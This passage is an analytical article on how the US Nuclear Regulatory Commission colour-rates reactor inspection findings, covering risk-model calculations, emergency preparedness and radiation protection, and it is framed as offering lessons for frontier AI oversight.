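# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates inspection findings that plant risk models do not cover, and what this offers frontier AI oversight

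## How the NRC rates inspection findings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. When its inspectors find that the company running a plant has fallen short in a way that matters, the agency rates the shortcoming Green, White, Yellow or Red, from very low to high significance for safety or security. The colour helps determine how much extra inspection the plant receives. For much reactor equipment, NRC analysts work out the colour from a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. These models do not cover emergency planning, radiation protection, security and some unusual areas of reactor safety, so the agency rates findings there using planning standards, dose limits, flowcharts and structured judgment. Regulators of frontier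 AI (the most capable AI systems) have no mature risk model for any part of their field, so the methods that work without one are of most interest to them.

The colours belong to the Reactor Oversight Process, which began on 1 April 2000. Its predecessor had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0014, 2026). The new process divides plant performance into seven areas, called cornerstones. Four concern the reactor: initiating events (preventing upsets that challenge the safety systems), mitigating systems (the equipment that responds to an accident), barrier integrity (the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment, which keep radioactive material in) and emergency preparedness. Two concern radiation safety, one for workers and one for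 the public. The seventh is security.

### From a broken pump to a finding

Suppose an inspector learns that a standby cooling pump would not have started if the operators had needed it. This is an "issue of concern", which the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) is an observation that may affect safety or security and so warrants further inspection or evaluation. The inspector must then decide whether there was a "performance deficiency", which means that the licensee (the company that holds the NRC licence to operate the reactor) failed to meet a requirement or its own standard, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.

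The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the colours, treats the broken pump as a "degraded condition". The deficiency is the poor performance that was the proximate cause of that condition, such as the licensee's failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure. The finding is about that failure, and its colour measures how much the degraded condition raised risk.

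Because of this separation, the NRC gives no colour to equipment failures at plants that met every expectation, however serious the failures are. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) assigns them to the baseline risk of running a large industrial facility, though they may prompt the agency to reconsider its rules. Licensees cannot use good work to offset a finding. An inspector needs only a reasonable judgment that the deficiency contributed significantly to the condition, not a full root-cause investigation, which might take a licensee months.

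Next the inspector decides whether the deficiency is minor. Any deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding and gets a colour. Minor deficiencies get no colour, but the licensee must still correct any that breach the rules.

In 2026 the NRC changed how inspectors separate minor findings from Green ones. Inspectors had previously used general questions and examples to do this before starting the significance determination process, the set of procedures for choosing a colour. They interpreted the questions differently. According to NRC staff, the gap between the agency's regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the NRC gave it only once, inspectors left, and the problem kept appearing in surveys and evaluations until 2023. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on the deployment of nuclear energy, required the agency to report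 to Congress on improvements to its inspection programmes. The staff proposed moving the minor test into the colour procedures, where inspectors would answer specific questions for each cornerstone. The Commissioners who head the agency agreed in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 25 March, and the new text took effect on 18 May.

The change also raised the threshold for a finding. A deficiency now generally needs some "actual impact" to count as more than minor. A mistake that trips the reactor qualifies, but one that might make the plant less reliable in future does not. A deficiency is minor if the affected safety system has lost some margin but still works. The broken pump did not work, so its deficiency is a finding. NRC staff expected fewer Green findings in public reports and listed a possible loss of outside confidence among the drawbacks. The signatory for the NRC's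 Region III declined to concur, and the agency has kept the written objection to the new screening private. The NRC limited the revision to the boundary between minor and Green, and did not change how it evaluates potential White, Yellow and Red findings (together, "greater-than-Green").

### Two definitions for each colour

The manual pairs a verbal description with a number, the change in core-damage frequency (ΔCDF). ΔCDF is the estimated increase in core-damage events per reactor-year that the deficiency caused, compared with the plant's normal level.

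| Colour | ΔCDF per year | Description in words |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Acceptable performance; cornerstone objectives fully met; normal risk |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Acceptable performance, but outside the normal range of risk; objectives met with minimal reduction in safety margin |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Declining but still acceptable performance; objectives met with significant reduction in safety margin |
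| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Declining performance that may go with an unacceptable loss of safety margin, though enough may remain to prevent undue risk to the public |

A Green finding adds at most one expected core-damage event per million reactor-years, and a Red finding adds more than one per ten thousand reactor-years. A second scale, with each threshold ten times lower, rates findings by how much they increase the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

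The table gives no criteria for telling a "minimal" reduction in margin from a "significant" one, so any procedure that does not use ΔCDF has to supply its own tests. Pairing the descriptions with ΔCDF values also assumes that a White finding based on a description warrants the same response as one based on ΔCDF, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

### What the risk model does for the pump

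The pump finding first goes through a short list of screening questions. In the NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), one question is whether a single train of a multi-train system was out of action for longer than the operating limits in the plant's licence (its technical specifications) allow. A train is one of several parallel sets of equipment, any of which can do the job. Experience has shown that shorter outages rarely matter much, so if no other question points to a larger problem, the finding is rated Green and the evaluation ends. If the limit is three days and the pump was unable to run for 36.5 days, including repair time, an analyst must carry out a detailed risk evaluation.

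The analyst needs two frequencies from the plant's risk model. Let the baseline be 3 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage events per year, and let the figure with the pump out of service all year be 9 × 10⁻⁵. (Both numbers are invented, for ease of arithmetic.) The pump was out for a tenth of the year, so the year's frequency is a weighted average:

new annual CDF = (0.1 × 9 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁵) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵

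ΔCDF = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ − 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 6 × 10⁻⁶

The finding is White. The NRC's written formula weights both terms by the same fraction of the year, evidently by mistake, since the weights in an average must add up to one.

The same pump failure, caused by the same bad procedure, can be rated Green, White or Yellow depending on how long it goes unnoticed. Had the fault lasted 73 days, ΔCDF would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding Yellow. At six days, ΔCDF would have been just under 10⁻⁶ and the finding Green.

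When analysts rate a finding, they leave out any problems at the time that the deficiency did not cause. If a second pump was down for planned maintenance and a third had failed at random, analysts model both with their usual availability. If two independent findings overlap in time, analysts rate each as though the other did not exist.

The result still depends on assumptions about how equipment fails and what operators would do. Senior reactor analysts, the NRC's risk specialists, need 18 to 24 months of training before they run such analyses independently, and another analyst must check any evaluation that comes out greater-than-Green. But the model gives analysts a baseline to compare against and a fixed rule for weighing a problem's severity against its duration, and an official rating a gap in a plant's guard force has neither.

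The manual has thirteen appendices for different kinds of finding. Appendices A (reactors at power), G (shutdown), H (containment), J (steam generator tubes) and K (maintenance risk) are based on estimates of core damage or of a large release, as is much of F (fire protection). Appendices B (emergency preparedness), C and D (radiation safety for workers and the public), E (security), I (operator requalification) and L (plans for coping with extensive damage) are not based on these estimates. Appendix M provides qualitative criteria for cases that the other tools cannot handle. The split largely follows the cornerstones. In the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the chapter on overall plant assessment, the three cornerstones that rely on risk models are initiating events, mitigating systems and barrier integrity.

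### Risk-informed and risk-based

The NRC describes its process as risk-informed rather than risk-based, meaning that it considers qualitative insights and other relevant information as well as the numerical result of a risk assessment. A risk-based regulator would decide on the number alone, so it would rate the pump finding White at 6 × 10⁻⁶. A risk-informed regulator might also ask whether the operators could have started the pump by hand, and whether the model allowed for that.

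The difference is smaller than it sounds. The NRC's technical basis says the approach "might be considered" risk-based under the agency's own definition. Its justification is that engineers and decision-makers understand the influential assumptions well enough to challenge them, so the model serves as a framework for thought. By this reasoning, the label depends on how people use the model, and a panel that accepted the figure without examining it would be making a risk-based decision with the same formula.

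The traditional "other factors" include defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure is decisive. The NRC notes that risk models arguably account for such factors already. It is more wary of another traditional factor, management's general impression of a licensee's programmes, which had made earlier oversight considerably more subjective. The agency wanted to use numbers to limit this subjectivity without basing decisions on them alone. Procedures that do not calculate a change in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) need another way to limit subjectivity.

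### The panel and the licensee's reply

An inspector normally makes the first rating. If the finding is more than minor and does not screen as Green, the NRC considers convening an Inspection Finding Review Board, where managers agree on what the deficiency was and how to assess it. The board's chair then tells the licensee's senior management that further analysis will follow.

Any finding that looks greater-than-Green goes to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, a group of NRC managers who decide by consensus. A Green rating from the panel is final, but a White, Yellow or Red rating is preliminary, and the licensee may respond at a public conference or in writing. In the pump's case, the licensee might produce test records suggesting that the fault arose later than the inspector assumed, which would shorten the exposure time and could lower the colour. The panel considers the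 new material and issues a final rating, aiming to do so within 255 days of the problem's discovery.

NRC staff alone are responsible for the rating and do not negotiate it with the licensee. They must justify any rating above Green, but they need not prove their assumptions. They must use the best information available at the time and avoid choosing a more severe rating merely because they are uncertain. The panel has less discretion when a procedure is a flowchart. Departures from the flowchart should be extremely rare, staff must justify and document them, and a departure cannot by itself serve as precedent for later cases. A licensee that still disagrees may appeal if it meets certain preconditions, but the finding counts against the plant in the meantime.

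### From colours to oversight

A finding's final colour feeds into the Action Matrix, the table the NRC uses to set a plant's level of oversight based on its record. The other inputs are performance indicators, which are figures that licensees report every quarter and that receive colours on the same scale. The version of the matrix issued on 14 May 2026 has five main columns.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main NRC response |
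|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee itself identified | Routine baseline inspection |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White inputs | Supplemental inspection of the licensee's analysis of causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input | Deeper supplemental inspection, with an independent check on how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Broadest supplemental inspection, including safety culture; a letter recording the licensee's commitments; possible orders |
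| 5. Unacceptable performance | No reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

The White pump finding puts the plant in Column 2. It counts toward the plant's column until the licensee satisfies the supplemental inspection. To do so, the licensee must work out why its maintenance procedure was inadequate and correct the problem. If the licensee had identified the finding itself, the plant would have remained in Column 1, with a lighter follow-up inspection.

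The Commissioners approved that new allowance for self-identified findings, along with a new treatment of multiple Whites, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 26 January. Previously, multiple White inputs could move a plant to Column 3. Now they leave it in Column 2 however many there are, although the licensee must look for common causes when several fall in the same cornerstone. This change fits poorly with the practice of assessing each finding in isolation. The NRC justified that practice on the grounds that the Action Matrix would add the findings up afterwards, but adding up Whites no longer moves a plant to a higher column. The staff can still depart from the matrix if they judge its response inappropriate and the agency's top executive approves.

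Few plants leave the first column. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reported that five of the 95 operating US reactors were in the second column for 2025, before the new criteria took effect.

The NRC holds that the significance process alone cannot adequately characterise violations that are wilful, impede the regulator's work or have actual safety consequences. It handles these through traditional enforcement, which has its own severity levels. If the pump's maintenance records turned out to be forged, the NRC would pursue the forgery through traditional enforcement and still assign a colour to the deficiency that disabled the pump.

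## Emergency preparedness findings: lost and degraded planning functions

Emergency preparedness is the only one of the four reactor cornerstones that does not rely on a risk model. Analysts can estimate how much a broken cooling pump raises the likelihood of core damage, but a bad evacuation procedure does not affect that likelihood. If an accident happened, though, people near the plant might receive a radiation dose that a better procedure would have prevented. NRC inspectors therefore ask what the emergency plan could have achieved had the licensee needed it, and they use tables of examples to convert the answer into a colour rating. The current tables are in the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 18 May 2026.

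### Planning standards and planning functions

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.47(b), sets 16 planning standards for the emergency plans of licensees and the surrounding state and local authorities. The standards are worded broadly so that they can apply to power companies, county governments and very different sites. To rate findings, the NRC has restated each standard as one or more planning functions, which are the capabilities the standard is meant to secure. One function under the notification standard is the ability to alert state and local agencies within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Each plant carries out its functions through "program elements" such as procedures, telephone links, training and duty rosters. A licensee can break a requirement about one element and still be able to perform the function, so the finding's colour depends mainly on how the function is affected.

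Four standards count as risk-significant:

- classification, which means deciding how serious the emergency is;
- notification of the authorities and the public;
- dose assessment, which means estimating how much radiation is reaching people or may reach them;
- protective actions for the public, such as evacuation or sheltering.

If the plant fails at any of these, the authorities may act late or order the wrong measures. The NRC also treats staffing and emergency facilities as risk-significant for rating purposes, because the other four functions need people and a place to work. The remaining ten standards cover the assignment of responsibilities, outside support, communications, public information, emergency workers' radiation exposure, medical care, recovery planning, drills, training, and upkeep of the plan.

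According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), specialists from the agency and the industry, with input from the public, divided the standards into the two sets. They asked whether each standard directly affects the plant's ability to develop a recommendation for protecting the public and get it to the authorities in time. The agency cites no calculation to support the division, so it rests on the specialists' judgment.

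### Failures to comply

A finding follows one of two routes. A "failure to comply" is a flaw in preparedness, in which the plan, equipment, staffing or training breaks a requirement. Inspectors usually discover it on a routine visit. A "failure to implement" occurs when the plan was sound but the licensee's emergency team did not carry it out during a real radiological emergency.

To assess a failure to comply, the inspector first looks for the planning standard behind the broken requirement. If there is none, the deficiency is minor. Otherwise, the inspector identifies every planning function the deficiency affects and compares the deficiency with the examples for each function. The examples are a starting point, and where none fits, the inspector has to decide from the definitions whether the function is lost or degraded.

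A function is lost if the plant would not accomplish it in a real emergency. It is degraded if something is wrong but the inspector has reasonable assurance that staff would still accomplish it, though less well. The NRC sets no general figure for "reasonable assurance". Many borderline cases involve a delay, and the NRC then decides between loss and degradation mainly by how the delay would affect the plant's ability to produce an accurate and timely recommendation for the public.

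The resulting colours depend on the standard.

| Effect on the function | Classification, notification, dose assessment, public protective actions | Staffing and facilities | Other ten standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Yellow | White | Green |
| Degraded | White | Green | Minor |

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2003) introduced degradation as an intermediate level, so that a partial failure of a risk-significant function could be rated White rather than Yellow.

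The table has two exceptions. If a staffing or facilities problem completely disables one of the four main functions, the inspector may rate the problem Yellow against that function. Some failures under the drill standard can be rated White, for reasons explained below. No flaw in a plan can be rated Red.

Inspectors must consider mitigating factors before assigning any colour, and they must discuss every potential greater-than-Green finding with headquarters. The NRC expects them to apply the time limits and percentages in the examples as written. Departing from them requires a justification and the agreement of the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel.

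### Failures in a real emergency

US plants declare emergencies in four classes. From least to most serious, they are Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The colour of a failure to implement depends on the class and on whether the affected function was risk-significant. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2015) sets out the logic in a diagram, which gives these results:

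| Emergency class | Risk-significant function not carried out | Other planning function not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Red | Yellow |
| Site Area Emergency | Yellow | White |
| Alert | White | Green |
| Notification of Unusual Event | Green | Green |

This table shows the 2015 colours. The 2026 method uses the same two inputs, but its outcome is now subject to a review of mitigating factors.

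A licensee cannot get a lower colour by declaring too low an emergency class, because inspectors use the class that the plant should have declared. The NRC makes allowances for the confusion of a real event. If engineers misdiagnose the accident and a colleague's check corrects the error, there is no failure to implement. A late notification generally produces no finding if staff were busy with necessary safety work and the authorities still had the chance to protect people.

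When a bad procedure caused poor performance in a real event, inspectors rate the problem both as a failure to implement and as a failure to comply, and keep the higher colour. Failures in real emergencies generally rate higher because the NRC believes they may have a greater effect on the public, while a flaw that an inspector finds on a routine visit could affect the public only in a future emergency.

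### A faulty emergency action level

Each plant has a list of conditions that call for an emergency declaration, such as a large radioactive release. For each condition, the list gives one or more emergency action levels, the instrument readings or other signs at which staff must declare an emergency of a given class. If an engineer made an arithmetic error and set the threshold for a radiation monitor ten times too high, the reading would stay below it in an accident that warrants a General Emergency.

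If nothing else on the list would lead staff to declare that emergency, the plant has lost the classification function for that event and the finding is Yellow. If the list includes a second action level for the same condition, but it depends on laboratory analysis of a sample from the release, staff would declare the correct emergency but not within the required 15 minutes. The function is then degraded and the finding is White. If the second action level would lead to an accurate declaration on time, the finding is Green.

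Whether a second indicator can make up for a faulty one depends on which responds first. The NRC gives the example of two signs of fuel damage: the water level in the reactor vessel and the reading from a radiation monitor in the drywell (the part of the containment around the vessel). The water level falls before the core is damaged, so staff can still use it to declare an emergency on time if the monitor's threshold is wrong, and the finding can be Green. If the water-level threshold is wrong, the finding can be White, because staff must wait for the monitor, which responds only once the core has been damaged.

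The consequences shrink for the lower classes.

| Class affected | Never declared | Declared late | Declared on time through another action level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Emergency | Yellow | White | Green |
| Site Area Emergency | White | Green | Reconsider whether minor |
| Alert or Unusual Event | Green | Green | Reconsider whether minor |

The two "reconsider" entries come from the 2015 diagram, since the 2026 examples do not cover those cases.

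An action level that has been wrong for a month gets the same colour as one that has been wrong for five years, whereas the pump's colour depends on how long the fault lasted. The NRC may, however, use its discretion over old design errors that have no link to the licensee's present performance. The colour is also the same if the plant was shut down when the inspector found the error, because the error could have been there at full power. Instruments that are briefly out of service do not count as faulty action levels if the licensee is repairing them promptly.

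The 2026 text leaves open whether a different initiating condition (IC) can count as a backup, which could change a finding's colour. Its guidance allows credit for other emergency action levels (EALs) under the same IC, but generally not for other ICs. However, the new table of examples allows a White rating where "other EALs or ICs" would still lead staff to declare the emergency, but late. The 2015 table mentioned only EALs. If the only backup is a different IC, an inspector could cite the guidance to support Yellow, and the licensee could cite the table to support White.

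### When the plant would raise too great an alarm

If the engineer's error had instead made the threshold ten times too low, staff would declare a General Emergency when the plant was in a milder state. The finding is White if the county's procedures call for automatic evacuation on hearing of a General Emergency, because people would leave their homes unnecessarily. It is Green if the only result would be a needless declaration.

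The White rating applies only if the declared class would automatically trigger the offsite response, or if the error would lead the licensee itself to recommend protective action. Inspectors disregard what officials might choose to do. The NRC treats classification as degraded rather than lost here because the other action levels still work.

The NRC rates needless evacuation greater than Green because it exposes people to health risks without sparing them any radiation dose. NRC comments on a June 2020 petition about protective actions refer to an extensive literature on the unintended harm such actions can do.

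If the over-classification happens in a real event, the colour depends on what officials did. It is at least Green. Sheltering or early school closures may make it White, and an evacuation of the general public may make it Yellow. The 2015 text read "is White" and "is Yellow". The NRC can lower the rating to Green if the officials' response was clearly inappropriate, such as an evacuation after only an Alert.

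The standards do not treat needless evacuation consistently. If the cause is a bad classification process, the finding is White. If the process for choosing protective actions would recommend evacuating areas where the predicted dose does not justify it, the finding is Green. The NRC added an example of such over-cautious recommendations in 2015, after issues arose in enforcement case EA 15-072. If the fault lies in the dose projections, the finding is White where the process is "compromised" and Yellow where it is "incapable" of supporting the right recommendation. The effect on the people evacuated would be the same in each case, but inspectors rate each affected function separately, so the rating depends largely on where they locate the fault.

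Another pair of dose-assessment examples, one Yellow and one White, can both fit the same outage. Both cover a plant where every method of dose assessment, including backups, has been out of action for more than 24 hours. The White example adds that there are no compensatory measures. The Yellow example adds that the licensee cannot make an immediate assessment, but that seems to follow from the outage itself.

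### Backups, stopgaps and the clock

The second action level in the first example was a "mitigating factor", something already in place that lets staff accomplish the function despite the deficiency. A "compensatory measure" is a stopgap that the licensee introduces after discovering the problem. If a private telephone link to the authorities fails, a company microwave link may qualify even if it doesn't perform as well, provided staff can still reach every agency without significant delay. Inspectors check that the licensee has written the stopgap into its instructions, that staff know about it and have any training they need, and that the equipment is available. For sirens and other public alerts, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must also review the measure. Mitigating factors and compensatory measures can lower the finding's colour, but the licensee has still broken the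 requirement.

Many examples give the licensee a fixed period to act, starting from the "time of discovery". This is when the licensee knew or should have known of the condition. If staff missed an earlier chance to notice it, the period starts at the first missed chance.

Suppose the ventilation fails in a plant's technical support centre, an emergency facility for engineers, so that nobody could work there. A log records the failure on 1 March, but nobody acts on it. An inspector notices on 12 March, and the licensee opens a substitute room that afternoon. The time is counted from 1 March, because staff should have known about the failure then. The function was therefore unavailable for 11 days without a compensatory measure, longer than the seven-day limit for White. Counted from 12 March, the delay would have been only a few hours, less than even the 24-hour limit in the Green example.

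This clock differs from the pump's exposure time, which starts when the pump becomes unable to run. If no reasonable check would have revealed the ventilation failure before 12 March, the inspector assumes that it began then, even if the room had been unusable for a year. The NRC judges how promptly and how well licensees respond because they do not control every hardware failure. This is fair to the licensee, but the recorded time can be far shorter than the time the public went without protection.

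In the examples for the public alert system, which is mostly sirens, the rating depends on how large a problem is and how long it lasts. These examples apply when deficiencies in the licensee's testing and maintenance disable part of the system.

| Length of outage from discovery | White if the share out of service is above | Yellow if the share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 48% | 80% |
| 90 days | 24% | 40% |
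| 6 months | 12% | 20% |

Multiplying share by time gives the same result for each threshold in every row. Taking six months as 180 days, the White threshold is equivalent to losing the whole system for 21.6 days and the Yellow threshold to losing it for 36 days. For an actual loss of the whole system, the NRC uses rounder limits of 25 and 35 days. The sirens, like the pump, therefore have a fixed rate of exchange between severity and duration, but setting it required no estimate of accident frequency. However, going from the White threshold to the Yellow one takes only about 1.7 times as much outage, whereas ΔCDF has to rise tenfold.

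In other examples, the color depends on the number of agencies affected or the distance from the plant. A process that cannot alert any of the responsible agencies within 15 minutes is Yellow, and one that can alert only some of them in that time is White. Failure to recommend necessary protection is Yellow for areas within five miles of the plant and White for areas between five and ten miles away.

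### Mistakes in drills

Under the NRC's rules, a weakness in an emergency team's performance during an exercise is not a performance deficiency if the licensee identifies it in its own review of the exercise and then corrects it. The NRC reasons that penalties for admitting weaknesses would discourage licensees from finding them, and real performance could then get worse.

The NRC penalizes licensees for missing a weakness in a drill or exercise, or for failing to fix it. If a team gets a classification wrong in a full-scale exercise and the licensee's reviewers do not notice, the finding may be White. The rating is this high partly because overlooked failures make a performance indicator unreliable. Licensees report their teams' success rates in drills as this indicator, which stays Green at 90% or above. A missed weakness in a small training drill is Green at most.

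Inspectors use the whole record to judge whether a licensee has corrected a repeated weakness. They do not treat one recurrence or one good performance, perhaps by a well-drilled team, as proof either way. The NRC typically expects corrections within 90 days for risk-significant functions and 180 days for the others.

These rules cover how people perform. If the exercise shows that a procedure is wrong, the licensee gets a finding for the procedure even if its own reviewers spotted the error.

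### Does the chance of an accident matter?

The NRC holds that the probability of an accident requiring the emergency plan "has no relevance" to the colour of a preparedness finding. It was already making this argument in 2003, and the current text gives a fuller version. First, the agency requires emergency plans as a prudent extra layer of defence in depth, and did not derive the requirement from calculated accident probabilities. Second, plans must cover a spectrum of accidents, from likelier, milder ones to rarer, more severe ones, and no single sequence can represent them all. Third, by the time a licensee activates its plan in a radiological emergency, "the event has occurred (i.e., probability = 1.0)".

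The NRC requires emergency planning out of prudence, but that does not settle how it should rank breaches of the requirement. The NRC says it also requires containment out of prudence, yet it rates containment findings by their effect on the frequency of a large release.

The variety of accidents does not rule out using probability in principle either, because risk models are designed to add up many accident sequences with different frequencies. Estimating how much harm a planning failure would do in each sequence may well be hard, but that practical difficulty does not make probability irrelevant.

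The third premise has more to it, and some simple algebra shows how much. Let *f*ᵢ be the yearly frequency of accident type *i*, and let *h*ᵢ be the extra harm that a planning deficiency would cause in that accident. The expected extra harm per year is

*S* = Σ *f*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

Let *F* be the total frequency of accidents that require the plan. Assuming that such an accident has happened means dividing by *F*:

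*S*/*F* = Σ (*f*ᵢ/*F*)*h*ᵢ

*F* is the same for any two deficiencies at the same plant, so dividing by it cannot change which is worse. To this extent the NRC is right, and inspectors can rank planning failures without knowing how often accidents happen. But the ranking still depends on the fractions *f*ᵢ/*F*, which are the shares of each type among all the accidents in which the plant would need its plan. Other things being equal, a deficiency that matters in most of these accidents is worse than one that matters in few.

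In a hypothetical set of 100 General Emergencies, a faulty action level would cause staff to miss the five that arise in one particular way, while a broken notification process would delay the warning in all 100. If each failure does the same harm whenever it matters, the notification problem is 20 times as serious. Both are rated Yellow, because a faulty action level qualifies for that rating even if staff would miss a General Emergency for only one "particular off normal event".

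The NRC explains in its technical basis that a faulty action level has an effect only if that class of emergency occurs, whereas a notification problem could affect every class. It uses this to justify considering the class when rating action levels. But the resulting scale accounts only for how severe each class is, not how often it occurs. A General Emergency rates highest because it is the most dangerous.

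The time limits are also hard to reconcile with a probability of 1. If the accident has already happened, it makes no difference whether the support centre has been closed for six days or eight. The length of an outage affects the public only because a longer outage is more likely to coincide with an accident. The limits could instead be meant to measure how slowly the licensee responded, which would fit the rule about time of discovery. If so, the colour reflects the licensee's diligence as well as the danger to the public.

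A better argument for leaving out accident frequencies is that the estimates may be wrong. The NRC's technical basis describes emergency planning as the last line of defence and a provision for uncertainty in design and operation, including operator error. If the agency were lenient on planning failures wherever its models showed accidents to be rare, oversight would be weakest in cases where a model had missed something, when people would most need the plan. This argument does not require anyone to set a probability to 1, and it allows a rough ranking of how often each function would matter, which the present tables provide only in part.

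### The ten standards that lost their White findings

Under the 2015 method, a finding of a lost planning function under one of the other standards was generally rated White. In SECY-22-0089 (dated 22 September 2022 in the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2022*), NRC staff proposed limiting greater-than-Green findings to the four risk-significant standards and the two for staffing and facilities. Findings under the other ten would be Green.

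In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Commissioner Crowell (2023) wrote that the staff aimed to concentrate inspection resources on the standards that matter most to public health and safety. The staff had also acknowledged that outsiders might conclude the other ten standards had become less important. Crowell approved the change and encouraged the staff to stress that licensees must still meet all 16. The other four Commissioners also approved it (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2023), and the NRC issued the decision on 9 February 2023. The new method took effect more than three years later, together with changes under the ADVANCE Act and an executive order.

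By then the revision had gone further than the proposal Crowell had described. It lowered losses under the ten standards from White to Green, and many lesser problems from Green to minor, so those problems no longer receive a colour.

| Problem | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency organisation lacks the authority or resources to respond around the clock | White | Green |
| Outside medical, fire or police support no longer meets the plan's commitments | White | Green |
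| Lapsed training leaves a key emergency role without 24-hour cover | White, or Green after two years of Green indicators | Green |
| Team performs so poorly in an exercise that the NRC requires another | White | Green |
| Support agreement has lapsed, but the other party is still willing to help | Green | Minor |
| Unqualified staff are on the emergency duty roster | Green | Minor |
| Breach of a requirement that supports no planning standard | Green | Minor |

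The ten standards include hospital care for contaminated casualties, working communications and the training of emergency staff, so Crowell's term "documentation-related" understates several of them. The NRC's rule for knock-on effects is a better defence of how it treats the ten. If a problem under one of them impairs a risk-significant function, inspectors rate the damage to that function. A communications failure that left the plant unable to alert any outside agency within 15 minutes would still be Yellow, under the notification standard. The drill standard works similarly, so a missed classification error in an exercise can be White. The 2026 text also allows higher ratings under any of the 16 standards in a real emergency, an exception missing from the Commissioners' short memorandum.

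A serious failure with no direct link to those functions does not affect the plant's position in the Action Matrix. For example, if no hospital or ambulance service has agreed to treat contaminated casualties, the finding is Green, though the licensee must still correct the problem.

The Green rating for a required repeat exercise is the hardest of the new ratings to defend. One ground for requiring a repeat is that the NRC "cannot find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can be taken" in a radiological emergency. The agency will not issue an operating licence without that same assurance. Yet the example rates such a case Green, which by its general definition means that the plant fully meets the objectives of the cornerstone. In the 2026 text, the NRC also notes that even a White finding, which is more serious than Green, is compatible with reasonable assurance. Other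 parts of the system might still respond if the drill indicator falls below 90% or inspectors trace the poor performance to a flaw in a risk-significant function. If neither happens, the plant stays in the column for routine inspection.

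## Radiation protection findings: dose and legal limits as the measure

A plant can give a worker too much radiation, or leak contaminated water into a river, without making core damage any more likely. These failures can harm people, but their ΔCDF would be zero in a plant risk model. The NRC instead rates most of them by comparing the dose people received with the legal limit.

According to the NRC's *SECY-07-0112* (2007), a staff paper on rating radioactive spills and leaks, the agency knew when it designed the Reactor Oversight Process that probabilistic risk assessment did not generally suit radiation safety. Panels of experts set the thresholds between colours instead. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* says the panels based these thresholds partly on the response they expected the agency to make to each kind of failure. The colours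 therefore reflect a decision about oversight as well as an estimate of danger.

The NRC measures dose in rem, or in thousandths of a rem (mrem). The yearly whole-body limit is 5 rem for a worker and 100 mrem for a member of the public. These limits already reflect a judgment about probability. In its last major revision, in 1991, the NRC used the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. According to a 2026 NRC rule proposal, the agency set the workers' limit so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. Inspectors can therefore compare a dose with the limit without estimating that risk again.

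### Overexposed workers

The current method for workers is the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 3 August 2026. A deficiency is more than minor if it did any of the following:

- caused an overexposure (a dose above the legal limit) or a "substantial potential" for one;
- gave one person at least 100 mrem of unplanned dose;
- made one of three protective barriers ineffective: identifying hazards, controlling them or monitoring workers.

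A failure in hazard identification and control counts only where the dose rate is at least 1,000 mrem an hour at 30 centimetres, or where the air holds at least 100 times the concentration that a worker could breathe for a full working year without exceeding the intake limit. A monitoring failure counts if the licensee skipped required monitoring or lost its ability to assess dose.

A finding with no overexposure is now Green. For overexposures, the colour depends mainly on how far the dose exceeded the limit. The earlier colours come from the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2003).

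| Worker's dose | 2003 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit, up to 2 times | Yellow | White, or Yellow for external dose in a very high radiation area |
| Above 2 times, up to 5 times | Yellow | Yellow |
| Above 5 times | Red | Red |
| Skin dose from a radioactive particle, up to 5 times the skin limit | White | White |
| Skin dose from a radioactive particle, above 5 times the skin limit | Yellow | Yellow |

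Findings involving radioactive particles get lower colours because the particles irradiate only a tiny patch of skin, which carries less cancer risk than the same dose to the whole body.

Suppose a licensee fails to survey a room before sending in a technician, and the dose rate there is 60 rem an hour, or 1 rem a minute. The technician has received no other dose that year. If the technician leaves after four minutes, the dose is 4 rem and the finding is Green. The same mistake is rated White if the technician leaves after seven minutes, Yellow after eleven and Red after 26.

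### Near misses

In the four-minute case, the technician may have left only because a phone rang. The NRC calls this a substantial potential for overexposure, because it was "fortuitous" that the dose stayed below the limit. Inspectors identify one by considering whether a minor change in circumstances could reasonably have caused an overexposure. The worker might have stayed longer or stood closer, the source might have been stronger, or someone might have moved an object that happened to be blocking the radiation.

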